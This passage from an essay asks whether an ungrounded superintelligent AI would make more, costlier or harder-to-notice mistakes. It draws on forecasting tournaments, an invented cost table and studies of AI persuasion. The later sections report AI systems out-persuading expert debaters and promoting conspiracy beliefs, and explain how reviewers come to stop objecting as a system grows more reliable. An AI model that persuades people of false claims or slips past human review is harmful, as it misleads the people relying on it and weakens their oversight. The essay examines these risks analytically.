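Forecasting offers some of the best evidence against the argument for concern, because events in the world determine the answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best AI forecasters with ten professional forecasters from the prediction site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

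Other results also suggest rough equality. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks they are close.

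This would surprise someone who believed that text-trained systems only rearrange words. Still, these systems get a lot of help. The leading one on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Some questions also come with the current price from a prediction market, which already reflects many people's judgment. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price they received. The superforecasters hadn't either, but a system can score well on those questions by staying close to the price.

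Forecasting is also easier than planning because a forecaster predicts what will happen while other people make the decisions, which requires only conditioning on what has been observed. A planner needs to know what an intervention would do. The Stockholm café's sales records, for example, were enough to forecast that it would sell nothing outside its opening hours, but not to show whether it should open earlier.

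The tournament results show that a system can use text and search to predict public events accurately a few months ahead. They provide much less evidence about whether it could predict effects of novel actions that take decades to appear.

### Would it make mistakes more often?

A superintelligent system without grounding would probably not be more prone to error than human experts, because a system that made more mistakes than doctors about medicine and more than engineers about bridges wouldn't count as superintelligent. Richens and colleagues also proved that success at enough long-range goals requires an accurate model of the environment. A superintelligent system with no grounding of any kind may therefore be impossible, unless people do all the acting and observing for it.

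The definition allows some exceptions, because a superintelligent system has to be better than people in nearly every field, not every field. The theorem also permits large relative errors about rare events. In philosophy, where a system's views can be consistent and still wrong, it might be hard to establish whether the system is better than people.

A poorly grounded system would probably make more mistakes than an equally capable one with better grounding, mainly about situations that people have rarely described and whose results take a long time to appear. Nobody has built two such systems to compare. Even a large difference in those situations might barely affect the overall error rate, because most questions are about more ordinary ones.

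### Would its mistakes cost more?

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still do a lot of harm in total. In the invented example below, a system makes mistakes a tenth as often as people do, but each mistake does a hundred times as much harm because people give the system larger decisions.

| Who makes which decisions | Chance of a mistake | Cost of each mistake | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
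| People, small decisions | 1 in 100 | £10,000 | £100 |
| System, large decisions | 1 in 1,000 | £1 million | £1,000 |
| People, large decisions | 1 in 100 | £1 million | £10,000 |

Mistakes do ten times as much harm per decision in the second row as in the first. But if people would otherwise have made the large decisions themselves, the third row is the right comparison, and the system reduces the harm by nine tenths. The harm increases only if the system leads people to attempt things they wouldn't have tried without it, such as redesigning a national power grid in a month.

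Widespread use of one system adds the risk that everyone gets the same bad advice at once. Suppose 1,000 towns each ask a local expert how to treat their drinking water, and each expert has a 1% chance of being wrong. About ten towns will get bad advice, and they can learn from the other 990. If all the towns instead ask the same system, and it has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, then usually no town will get bad advice, but one time in a thousand they all will. The average number of towns affected falls from ten to one. However, a disaster in all of them at once could do far more than 1,000 times the harm of a disaster in one, since no town would be left to send help or clean water.

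A superintelligent system's mistakes would probably do more harm, mostly because people would rely on it so heavily. Weak grounding would make this worse if the system's errors were concentrated in rare and irreversible events. People can limit the harm without improving the system's grounding by trying a plan in one town first and keeping some decisions reversible.

### Would people find its mistakes harder to notice?

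Current AI systems are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including champion debaters, in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, AI raised donations to a charity more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

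The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems gave. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also bad at detecting false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

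These systems were trying to persuade, which an adviser might not do. Linch (2026), writing for Forethought, doubts that the advantage extends far outside experiments. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points about ten months later. But even a short-lived effect could lead someone to approve a dangerous plan that day.

Facts can persuade people of true things too. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points when an AI offered only relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade. An AI that had to argue without evidence was much less effective. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. Telling the model to provide only accurate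 information made it far worse at promoting them, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

That instruction works because the model can tell which of its claims are false. A system with a mistaken world model could follow it perfectly and still give bad advice, because it would believe what it said. Its advice would also lack some signs of lying. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), being right made human persuaders significantly more convincing but didn't significantly help AI ones. This may be because people are bad at deliberate deception. When the two sides genuinely disagreed, being right made little difference.

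As a system becomes more reliable, its remaining mistakes can become harder to catch. Suppose a reviewer objects to 90% of the system's bad plans and, by mistake, to 1% of its good ones. If one plan in 100 is bad, about 48% of the reviewer's objections are correct. If the system improves until only one plan in 1,000 is bad, only about 8% are. Colleagues who notice how many objections are false alarms may stop listening, and the reviewer may stop objecting.

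Whether people will defer is less certain. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, participants often failed to name a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned, so they did not accept everything it said. However, a superintelligent system would have a much better record than those chatbots, and people facing deadlines or competition may not wait to check its work.

A superintelligent system without grounding would probably make mistakes that are harder to notice than a human expert's, especially in fields where nobody can test the answer quickly. The difficulty would depend on whether anyone else had the contact with the world that the system lacked. Staff at the Stockholm café objected to the 120 eggs immediately because they could see there was no stove. If a system proposed a new material for water pipes that slowly released a poison nobody had studied, the engineers reviewing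 the plan would have no similar way to see the problem.
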